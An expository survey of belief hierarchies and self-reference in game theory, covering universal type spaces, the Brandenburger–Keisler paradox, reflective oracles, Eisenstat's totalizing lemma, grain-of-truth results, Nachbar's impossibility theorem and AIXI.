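A universal space is also complete. Suppose some belief about the coin and Bob's types belonged to none of Ann's types. We could add a new type for Ann with this belief, and the enlarged space would map into the universal one. Because such maps are unique, this map must send each old type to itself. It must therefore send the new type to an old type with the same belief, which contradicts the assumption that no old type had it.

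If beliefs are sets of possible states, the same reasoning shows that a universal space would have to be complete, but a counting argument shows that no space is complete, so no universal space exists. Martin Meier's *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* studies probabilities that need to add up correctly only for finitely many events at a time. With these probabilities, a universal space exists if only a suitably limited collection of sets must have probabilities, but not if every set must have one.

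### Why knowledge has no universal space

In a knowledge space, each player considers a set of states possible, and this set always includes the actual state. A player knows a statement if it is true in every state in that set. The argument from completeness does not apply directly to knowledge spaces, because adding a new type can violate the condition that the set includes the actual state.

Heifetz and Samet trace the difference between knowledge and probability to infinite sequences of statements. Suppose Ann knows only that Bob is thinking of a whole number. She knows that the number is below some n, but there is no particular n that she knows it is below. If Ann instead assigns probabilities, the probability that the number is below n must approach 1 as n grows. A player's probabilities for statements at finite levels therefore determine all her other probabilities, but her knowledge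 of these statements may not determine the rest of her knowledge.

*Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) describes an example in which two players are each sober or drunk at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how a coin fell. A player who is sober at any later stage knows whether the other was sober at the previous stage. Both players eventually become drunk and stay drunk through the remaining finite stages.

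We can add a stage that comes after all the finite ones. A player who is sober at this stage knows whether the other's final bout of drunkenness began at an even or an odd stage. The player could not have learned this from the finite stages, because the other might have stayed sober for any number of stages after the player's own last sober stage. Whether a player is sober at the added stage is therefore a new fact for the other to be uncertain about. The sequence can continue in the same way, with another such stage after each further infinite run.

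The rank of a knowledge space is the number of levels of questions about who knows what that are needed before further levels add no new distinctions. Heifetz and Samet measure rank with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity. In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, they construct spaces of every rank and prove that a map that preserves knowledge never leads to a space of lower rank. There is therefore no universal space, one into which every other space maps, because it would have some rank and spaces of higher rank could not map into it. By contrast, probability spaces never need more than the finite levels.

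Roy and Pacuit reply that this result depends on how universality is defined. Universal spaces exist if they only have to account for what players can express in finite sentences about knowledge. On their view, the answer depends on the players' language, as it also does in Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox.

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Brandenburger and Keisler again model a player's beliefs as a set of possible states, which need not include the actual one. A player believes a statement if it is true in every state the player holds possible. A player assumes a statement if it is true in exactly those states and no others, so an assumption is the player's strongest belief. The paradox is that the following statement cannot be true: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

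The sentence is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. "Bob's assumption is wrong" means that Bob does not hold Ann's actual state possible.
2. "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" means that this is so in every state of Bob's that she holds possible. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes it.
3. "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" means that the states of Ann's that Bob holds possible are exactly those in D.
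4. The full sentence means that Bob assumes D in every state of his that Ann holds possible.

Suppose the full sentence is true when Ann is in state x. If x is in D, take any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible. Bob assumes D in that state, so he considers x possible. But because x is in D, Bob does not consider x possible in any such state, which is a contradiction. If x is not in D, then Bob considers x possible in some state that Ann considers possible. He assumes D in that state, so x must be in D, which is also a contradiction.

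A complete model only needs types for statements that are true somewhere, so the argument works only if D is not empty. Brandenburger and Keisler address this by adding simple statements such as "Bob rules out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing". If players can assume each of these where required, D cannot be empty. Every model therefore fails for at least one statement on a short list.

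It follows that no model is complete for its own first-order language, in which statements about what each player holds possible can be combined using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A counting argument could not have shown this, because a language with a finite vocabulary has only countably many sentences, so an infinite set of types is large enough to have a type for each sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler even construct complete models for first-order languages that cannot express what the players hold possible.

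The paradox needs assumption as well as belief. Suppose each of Ann's types considers exactly one of Bob's states possible, and each of Bob's states is considered possible by at least one of her types. Then Ann has a type that believes any given statement true in at least one of Bob's states. The same can hold for Bob's types. But no type in this model can assume a statement that is true in more than one state.

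A more useful escape is to remove "not" from the language. Brandenburger and Keisler let T be the set of infinite strings of zeros and ones, which can be mapped continuously onto any compact metric space. If S is compact and metric, the non-empty closed subsets of S × T form such a space, so a continuous map can assign each type the subset it assumes, with every subset assumed by at least one type. Statements built without negation define closed sets in this model, so the model is complete for them. The players can assume that D is false, if it is false somewhere, but their language has no sentence that expresses D.

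The theorem also applies to the universal type space, even though that space contains every probability measure on its states. Suppose Ann considers a combination possible if she gives positive probability to every open region around it. The set of combinations she considers possible is then always closed, so there is a first-order statement that is true somewhere but that no type assumes.

### Reducing two players to one

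Abramsky and Zvesper derive the paradox from Lawvere's argument by reducing the two-person model to a relation R between Ann's states. R(x, z) is true if Ann, in state x, considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her state z possible. R is therefore an evaluation table whose rows and columns are both labelled by Ann's states.

Suppose that for every statement p about Ann, there is a state x in which she holds at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes p. In each of Bob's states that she holds possible, Bob holds z possible exactly when p(z) is true. Therefore R(x, z) is true exactly when p(z) is true, so row x of the table is p. Lawvere's argument now applies. Let p(z) be "R(z, z) is false", and let x be the state for this p. Then R(x, x) is true exactly when it is false.

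The sentence combines "believes" with "assumes" because the derivation uses both. Bob's assumption supplies the row, and Ann's belief links that row to one of her own states. Abramsky and Zvesper prove that longer chains work the same way, as in "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes". With only one player there is no chain, and completeness for assumptions is the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem.

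It also explains why positive languages are safe. Without negation, making a statement true can never make a statement built from it false. Operations with this property have fixed points under mild conditions, so Lawvere's theorem yields no contradiction. Limiting the size of beliefs also avoids the contradiction. For instance, Abramsky and Zvesper obtain a set of types in one-to-one correspondence with the finite subsets of S × T, although building it takes two infinite sequences of levels, one after the other.

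### What a complete type space leaves out

The universal type space does not give a player a way to compute its beliefs. In the coin example, the first-order beliefs alone include every number from 0 to 1, so there are more types than programs. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because second-order beliefs are already distributions over a continuum.

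Mertens and Zamir proved that any game of this kind can be approximated by one with finitely many states. This helps a player with limited memory, but two belief hierarchies count as close in this approximation if they nearly agree at the lower levels, even if they differ at a very high level. In some games, such a difference changes which action is best.

Completeness also does not make beliefs accurate. A complete type space includes a type of Ann who is certain that Bob is of type b1 even when he is of type b2, so it does not guarantee a grain of truth.

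Brandenburger and Keisler define a player's state as a strategy together with a type. Their construction doesn't use payoffs, so it also includes states in which the strategy is not optimal given the type's beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Ann wins if the coins match. One of Ann's types is certain that Bob will show heads. The model pairs this type with both "show heads" and "show tails", although only "show heads" is optimal.

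To find the players who act optimally, one must add the payoffs and keep only the states in which the strategy is a best reply to the type's belief. Game theorists then ask which strategies remain if the players also believe that the others act optimally, believe that the others believe this, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) defines this condition after defining the types and their beliefs. Friedenberg and Keisler explain that results of this kind need a rich supply of types. If a model lacks the belief that would justify a strategy, the analysis may reject the strategy for that reason alone.

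## Reflective oracles: answering questions about programs that use the answers

A complete type space contains every belief a player could hold, but it gives the player no way to work out a forecast. An oracle can supply one. In computability theory, an oracle is a device that a program can question while it runs, and it answers at once, even if no program could compute the answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether an ordinary program ever stops. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a halting oracle does not let two players forecast each other, because it cannot in general answer questions about programs that consult it. They define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

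### The rules for answering

The programs output 1 or 0, which can stand for pressing left or right. They can flip coins, including biased ones, and query the oracle. Each query has the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where p is a fraction. If M is certain to finish, the oracle must follow three rules.

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is "no".
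- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability.

The oracle answers randomly and independently each time, even when a question is repeated, so its probability of answering "yes" to each question describes it completely. The rules are circular because M's probability of outputting 1 may depend on the oracle's answers.

Suppose a program obtains its own code by quining and asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. It then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle must therefore randomise, which the rules permit only if the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. This happens when the oracle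 answers "yes" half the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this question the same way.

If the program asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle can no longer answer by tossing a fair coin. The program outputs 1 whenever the answer is "no", so the probability that it outputs 1 equals the probability that the oracle answers "no".

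| oracle's probability of "yes" | program's probability of outputting 1 | answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | always "yes" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | always "no" |
| 1 | 0 | always "no" |

If the oracle answers "yes" with probability below 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, so the oracle should always answer "yes". If it answers "yes" with probability above 0.7, it should always answer "no". Only a probability of 0.7 is consistent, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

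A program can't defeat the oracle by repeating its question. Suppose it asks about the threshold 0.5 twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability y, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − y)². That probability must equal 0.5, so y is about 0.293.

These programs resemble the agent in an earlier section that acts exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, but they don't need their own source of randomness because the oracle's answer is already random.

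### Why a reflective oracle exists

A single oracle has to answer every question consistently, including those about programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. They start with two infinite lists of probabilities. One gives a probability of "yes" for each question, and the other gives a probability that each program outputs 1. The lists need not agree, so the proof specifies how to correct them.

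1. For each question about a program M and a threshold p, compare M's listed probability with p. The corrected probability of "yes" is 1 if M's probability is higher and 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any number is permitted.
2. For each program, look one step ahead, treating a half-finished program as a program in its own right. If the program stops with output 1 or 0, its corrected probability is 1 or 0. If it takes an ordinary step, it receives the listed probability of the program that remains. If it flips a coin or questions the oracle, it receives the average over the two possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is.

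The permitted corrections form a convex set, because each number is either fixed or free within an interval. As M's listed probability falls past p, the required answer jumps from "yes" to "no", so Kakutani's theorem applies only if both answers are permitted at p. The theorem then gives a pair of lists that is a permitted correction of itself. Following a program's steps one at a time shows that if the program is certain to finish, its listed probability is its actual probability when it runs with these answers.

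The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.5 and "no" for thresholds above 0.8. Leike and colleagues let it answer in any way for thresholds in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) follows the stricter original construction, in which a single cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8 separates "yes" from "no". *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015) describes an early version of the oracle that returned 0 for any program that did not halt with every oracle.

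Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof for a finite group of programs that ask only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers. The game for the contrarian program with threshold 0.3 has three players.

The first player chooses the oracle's answer. Choosing "no" gives a payoff of 0.3, while choosing "yes" gives 1 if the second player chooses "no" and 0 otherwise. The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the second, with payoffs that make the second player choose "yes" exactly as often as the first at every equilibrium. If that frequency is y, the average payoff for "yes" is 1 − y. The first player is willing to randomise only if this equals 0.3, so y = 0.7. Without the second player, the payoff for "yes" would depend on whether the first player had chosen "no", so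 it would always be 0 and the first player would always choose "no".

Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers for a group of this kind. A single oracle that covers all programs still requires the infinite version.

### Making every program answer

The universal machine's table has blank entries because some programs never finish. A reflective oracle lets us fill them in. In 2017 Eisenstat proved what he called the totalizing lemma, which shows how to mechanically convert any program M that may use the oracle into a program M* that finishes with probability 1. M* is at least as likely as M to output each of 1 and 0.

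M* does not run M, so it can't get stuck in M's infinite loops. It keeps an interval, initially [0, 1], and repeats three steps.

1. Ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above the midpoint of the interval.
2. Flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, stop, and output 1 if the oracle's answer was "yes" or 0 if it was "no".
3. If the coin lands tails, keep the upper half of the interval after "yes" or the lower half after "no", and go back to the first step.

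If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the first four rounds are as follows.

| round | threshold | oracle's answer | output on heads | interval kept on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | yes | 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | yes | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

M* stops in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, and so on. By the end of round four, it has output 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 and output 0 with probability 1/4. The first number is the lower end of the interval, and the second is the distance from the upper end to 1. The same relation holds after every round. Since the interval narrows to 0.7, M* outputs 1 with probability 0.7 overall. M* takes two rounds on average, and it runs forever only if the coin lands tails every time, which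 has probability zero.

Random answers at ties do not affect the result. If M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer the first question either way. If it answers "yes", all later thresholds are above 0.5, so all later answers are "no", and M* outputs 1 only if the first coin lands heads. If it answers "no", all later answers are "yes", and M* outputs 0 only if the first coin lands heads. Either way, each output has probability 1/2.

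Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can answer "yes" only for thresholds up to 0.8 and "no" only for thresholds of at least 0.5. The interval therefore narrows to a number from 0.5 to 0.8, and M* outputs 1 with a probability in that range. The oracle's answers determine how M* divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs.

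Ordinary computation has no such conversion, because it would yield a total computable table that contains every total computable policy.

### A table that contains its own evaluator

We fix a reflective oracle and number all the programs that may consult it. Let E(i, x) be the probability that the converted version of program i outputs 1 on observing x. A policy is oracle-computable if some program that uses this oracle finishes with probability 1 on every observation and chooses each action with the policy's probability. By Eisenstat's theorem, every oracle-computable policy with two actions is a row of E.

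The result follows from the totalizing lemma. Suppose program i carries out a policy that outputs 1 with probability g(x) and 0 with probability 1 − g(x). The conversion cannot lower either probability. Since they already add up to 1, it cannot raise either, so E(i, x) = g(x).

A program in the policy class can also evaluate the table by using the oracle. Given i and x, it builds the converted version of program i and runs it on x, so it outputs 1 with probability E(i, x). It can estimate E(i, x) as accurately as required by continuing the binary search without the coin flips.

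The contrarian of this evaluator observes x, runs the converted version of x on x, and outputs the opposite. It halts with probability 1, so it is in the class and has some row k. Therefore E(k, k) = 1 − E(k, k), so E(k, k) = 1/2. This contrarian halts on its own code after a few oracle queries, whereas the universal machine's contrarian runs forever.

This table violates only the second of the diagonal argument's four premises, that some permitted map on the action values has no fixed point. The action values are now probabilities, and swapping the two actions leaves 1/2 unchanged. The other three premises hold: the evaluator answers with probability 1, the class contains the contrarian of each of its members, and the evaluator belongs to the class.

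Other maps on probabilities still have no fixed point. One sends every probability of at most 0.5 to 1 and every higher probability to 0. No program that uses the oracle can apply this map to every entry in the table. It would have to output 1 with certainty when an entry is exactly 0.5, but the oracle may answer at random there, and further questions can't rule out that the entry is very slightly higher. A program that asks whether an entry is above 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer gives a random output when the entry is exactly 0.5, so its probability of outputting 1 can match the forecast.

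Programs can therefore only approximate probabilities. Because the oracle can answer randomly at ties, two searches for the same probability can return different estimates, which could cause problems in a longer calculation that uses the probability several times. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) avoids this by having the program store its first estimate and reuse it whenever it needs the same probability to the same accuracy.

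The theorem depends on allowing random actions. No program that uses the oracle can evaluate a table of all the deterministic oracle-computable policies, because the original contradiction would return if every entry had to be 0 or 1.

A stronger deterministic oracle cannot replace a reflective one. Kusum notes that no program with such an oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the class the oracle defines, just as no ordinary program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff induction.

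Eisenstat also showed that the table satisfies a computable version of Garrabrant's stronger condition, ubiquity. This makes FairBot easy to write. On observing x, FairBot runs the converted version of x on FairBot's own code and copies the result, so it cooperates with x exactly as often as x cooperates with it. The theorem concerns functions that programs can compute with the oracle, so it does not settle Garrabrant's original question about topological spaces.

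Wyeth and colleagues extend reflective oracles to any finite number of actions. The oracle answers a separate question about each action, and the cutoffs for the actions must add up to 1. Without this condition, the oracle could treat a program that never stops as choosing each of three actions with probability 1/2. The existence proof is the same, except that the listed probabilities for each program must also add up to 1.

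### Why no program can replace the oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate, with an error of less than 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle answers "yes" to any question. A new contrarian could use this program to estimate the probability that the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether the contrarian outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. It would then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because its output would be deterministic, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0 or 1, and the estimate would be accurate enough to tell which. The contrarian would then always do the opposite of what the oracle says, which is a contradiction. A contrarian that queries the oracle doesn't cause this contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not the probability behind it.

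Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all the questions and searches for consistent answers in stages. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a trial probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^−k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects the trial probabilities if these steps already show that an answer breaks the rules. Otherwise, it refines the probabilities and adds another question at the next stage. If every refinement is rejected, it goes back and tries different probabilities.

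Each stage has only finitely many guesses, and some always pass every test, because rounding the probabilities of an actual reflective oracle gives guesses that do. The search therefore eventually settles on a sequence of guesses that approaches a reflective oracle, but as with Solomonoff induction, there is no way to tell when a guess is close. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable version that covers only programs with short running times. A later section discusses this restriction.

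Limit-computable reflective oracles are also too weak to solve the halting problem. If one could solve it, a program could use the halting answers to calculate that oracle's probabilities, which would make the contrarian just described possible. Leike and colleagues conclude that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. They attribute this weakness to the random answers, which leave out some of the information a halting oracle would give.

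A related problem, called consistent guessing, requires less information. Given a program that returns true, returns false or never stops, one must answer true or false, and the answer must match the program's output if there is one. *The Consistent Guessing Problem Is Easier than the Halting Problem* proves the claim in its title, although no program can solve the easier problem either. A commenter adds that some reflective oracles are weak enough to be called "low", which means that the halting problem for programs that use such an oracle is no harder than it is for ordinary programs.

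### Many oracles

The contrarian program allows the oracle only one way to answer, but other programs allow several. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can always answer "yes", always answer "no", or answer "yes" half the time, because in each case the program's resulting behavior makes the oracle's answers correct. The same program can therefore behave differently with different reflective oracles.

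Programs that never stop give the oracle even more freedom. If a program ignores its input n and loops forever without producing an output, the oracle may answer questions about it in any way that fits a single cutoff for each n. It could answer "yes" about the threshold 0.5 exactly when program number n halts, and its answers would then solve the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over sequences, one can build a reflective oracle that encodes it in this way, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. No single oracle can encode all such distributions, because there are only countably many programs.

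The choice of oracle matters when agents have to coordinate. Suppose two agents each press a left or right button, and each receives 1 if they press the same one and 0 otherwise. Each asks the oracle whether the other presses left with probability above 0.5, then presses left on "yes" and right on "no". A reflective oracle can make both press left, both press right, or each press left with probability 1/2, which are the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many moves and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes suitably written agents play it.

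Many reflective oracles can produce the same Nash equilibrium, because two oracles can give the same answers about the players in a game and different answers about other programs. *Forum Digest* therefore goes too far when it describes the correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria as one-to-one.

If the first agent consults an oracle that makes both agents press left, and the second consults one that makes both press right, they will press different buttons. Each oracle would be correct if both agents used it, but is wrong about an agent that uses the other oracle. The agents must therefore share an oracle, and knowing each other's code is not enough. Even with a shared oracle, they may fail to coordinate. If the oracle makes each agent press left with probability 1/2, they press the same button only half the time, because it draws their answers independently.

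Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but find it hard to justify for separate players. They think it makes more sense when an agent uses the same oracle to forecast both itself and its environment, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

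## Optimal agents that must count themselves among their hypotheses

With a reflective oracle, a program can evaluate every policy in its own class. An agent that interacts with unfamiliar agents must also learn which of those policies they follow, and it acts on what it has learned so far. Its policy is therefore a best response to its prior. Other agents of the same kind are guaranteed to learn to predict it only if their priors assign that best response positive probability, which is the grain of truth condition from an earlier section.

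### What a grain of truth guarantees

Suppose a forecaster gives weight w to the policy its opponent follows. The probability it gives to any record of play is then at least w times the probability under the true policy. Meulemans and colleagues explain that two classical results follow. First, with probability 1, the forecasts for the whole future converge to the true probabilities. Second, the total error is limited. Encoding the opponent's actions using the forecasts instead of the true probabilities takes at most log₂(1/w) extra bits in expectation, however long the game lasts. For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits. Neither result assumes that the opponent's behaviour is stable, so the opponent may be learning too.

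In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this convergence to infinitely repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues list the conditions: each player sees the others' past actions, knows its own payoffs, holds independent beliefs about each of the others, and maximises its expected discounted payoff given those beliefs. A player need not know the others' payoffs or assume that the other players are rational. But it must not consider impossible anything that has a positive probability of happening, which a grain of truth ensures.

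Kalai and Lehrer proved that, for every ε above 0, play almost surely eventually stays within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching policies. Roughly, once each player forecasts the others correctly, its best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to what they do.

Some small classes meet the conditions. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives 0. For each round t, one such class has a policy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. The class also has a policy with no set round, which defects only after the other player does.

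After any defection, every policy in this class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect first. For example, a patient player who is sure the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9. The best response is therefore always in the class, and Leike and colleagues conclude that two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

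A class of policies can be too small or too large to be useful. A class that holds only the policies of one Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every policy in it positive weight.

### Why the best response leaves the class

Leike and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma class no longer contains all its best responses if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose a very patient player gives probability 0.9 to an opponent who defects from round 10, and nearly all the rest to tit for tat. Its best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. If the opponent also defects in round 10, the player keeps defecting. If the opponent cooperates, it is almost certainly playing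 tit for tat, so the player accepts one round of retaliation and then returns to cooperation. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the other policies never cooperate again after a defection.

When the task is only forecasting, a forecaster's mixture can always be added to its own class, as Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues note in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). If the class has two hypotheses with weight 1/2 each, the mixture is their average. If that average is added as a third hypothesis and all three get weight 1/3, the new mixture is still the same average, so it belongs to its own class.

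Adding a best response to the class can change the mixture, and therefore the best response. Meulemans and colleagues trace the resulting loop for two players. If Bob adds Ann's policy to his class, his beliefs change, and his best response may change too. Ann must then add Bob's new policy to her class, which may change her best response. The loop ends only when a class already contains the best responses to beliefs over its policies.

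In matching pennies, no class of deterministic policies can end the loop. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, Bob wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If Ann considers only "always heads" and "always tails" as Bob's possible policies, her best response from the second round on is to copy his last coin, which neither policy does. If Bob then becomes sure that she copies him, he alternates between heads and tails. If Ann expects him to alternate, she alternates in step with him.

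Enlarging the classes without limit does not help. Suppose that both players follow deterministic best responses and that each has a grain of truth, meaning some weight on the other's policy. Each eventually forecasts the other's next coin with near certainty. Ann then shows the coin she forecasts, Bob shows the opposite of the coin he forecasts, and both win almost every round. This is impossible because only one of them can win each round, so at least one must lack a grain of truth.

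If both agents toss fair coins, the conflict disappears, because each correctly forecasts a 1/2 chance that the other's coin lands heads, and every policy is then a best response. But a Bayesian who is indifferent between heads and tails has no reason to toss a coin.

### The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this conflict is general. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, the result covers repeated games that meet two conditions. First, no player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do. Second, the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff the opponents can force on a player who replies optimally. Matching pennies meets both conditions. A player who commits to heads or tails can guarantee only 0, but one who replies optimally to the opponent's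 strategy averages at least 1/2, even if the opponent tosses a fair coin.

In such games, no class of policies meets all four of the following conditions.

1. Each player learns to predict the others' actions.
2. The class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails.
3. For some ε above 0, every randomising policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever takes actions that the randomising policy takes with probability above ε.
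4. Each player always has a policy in the class that comes within ε of the best response.

The second condition resembles the diagonal argument's premise that a class contains the contrarian of each of its members. The third prevents players from escaping by randomizing, because it requires the class to include a deterministic version of each player that randomizes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility result in 2001. They add to each payoff a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the players then fail to learn to predict each other and do not approach a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. After the random change, this has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the one who was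 losing would switch between heads and tails.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction avoids the problem for forecasting, but AIXI reintroduces it by adding a choice of actions. The difference depends on what a program can approximate from below.

A semimeasure ν assigns every finite record x a number ν(x) that is at least the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. For an ordinary probability distribution, the two are equal. If a program next prints "left" with probability 0.5, prints "right" with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever without printing another symbol, its next-symbol probabilities sum to 0.8 instead of 1. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below. One can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures because the list can include programs that run forever.

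Solomonoff induction predicts with the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)ν(x), summed over every ν on the list. The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Programs can approximate every term from below, and the sum of these approximations approximates ξ from below. The mixture is therefore lower semicomputable, so it is itself on the list.

AIXI uses the same kind of mixture over environments, but it must pick the action with the highest expected reward, which puts AIXI itself outside the class. As the estimates of two actions' values improve, the action that looks better may change many times. A program that approximates action probabilities from below can't follow these changes, because it can't lower an action's probability after raising it.

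Meulemans and colleagues report that exact AIXI with an unlimited planning horizon is not limit-computable. A version that only has to come within ε of the best value is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

An environment that contains a second AIXI depends on the second agent's choices, so it is not on the first agent's list and gets no weight. Neither the convergence theorem nor Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Two AIXI agents might still predict each other well, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

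Predicting actions and percepts together is not enough to fix this. Wyeth and Hutter define a joint AIXI that uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict the whole record, including its own actions. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the agent's behaviour is still not among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn some incomputable sequences.

### A class that contains its own optimal agents

Leike and colleagues replace the list of ordinary programs with a list of programs that may query one fixed reflective oracle. Since the oracle supplies the missing outputs when a program runs forever, every program on the list describes a complete environment. The list includes all computable environments and the agents that act optimally given a prior over the list.

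1. The mixture is in the class. To update its weights, the mixture program must divide by the probability it gave to the record so far. It can ask the oracle about its own earlier forecasts, and because these concern shorter records, the calculation is not circular.
2. A program can calculate expected rewards to any accuracy. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the rewards after the first 44 make up less than 1% of the largest possible total. A finite search is therefore enough for any required accuracy.
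3. A program can choose the better action. Let V(left) and V(right) be the two expected rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(left) − V(right) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. With values of 0.62 and 0.58, it is 0.52, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent presses left.

Estimates alone are not enough for the third step, because no estimate of finite accuracy can confirm that two actions are exactly tied. The oracle may answer at random when they are, since both actions are then optimal. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but they are usually outside the class.

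A game together with the programs of all the other players is a program that queries the oracle, so it is one of the environments in the class. Each agent therefore gives some weight to a world that contains other agents as capable as itself.

### Bayesian players in a known game

Leike and colleagues claimed that this construction also satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, say that the earlier paper did not state or prove this entirely correctly, and they supply a proof. They construct a mixture policy ζ that is itself oracle-computable and gives weight to every oracle-computable policy. Each player expects every other player to follow ζ and plays a best response that it can compute with the oracle. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any repeated game with computable payoffs.

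In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, their play approaches fair coin-tossing. As their forecasts improve, heads and tails become equally good, and the oracle's random answers at ties determine which one each player chooses, so the players randomise without setting out to.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates his third condition. The proof is again a diagonal argument, but here it removes an obstacle to prediction. Consider the policy that in round t queries the oracle on whether the t-th program on the list is more likely to show heads than tails, and then shows the opposite side. If the t-th program is deterministic, the policy is certain to disagree with it in round t. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one takes at least one action to which this policy gives probability zero.

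Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. First, their class is countable, so payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle determines how to complete the programs that run forever, which gives it enough influence on the mixture to make the two coins exactly equal in value.

The first reply implies that the convergence theorem almost never applies to Foster and Young's randomly altered games. There are only countably many programs, so a number drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being computable. A reflective oracle can encode any given payoffs, so the theorem could perhaps be extended to any one altered game, but the players would then need an oracle made for that game.

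### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth is less useful when the players also have to learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies between two agents who do not know which game they are playing. The first agent, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads. The first agent wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round if the other kept its pattern, the first by always showing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

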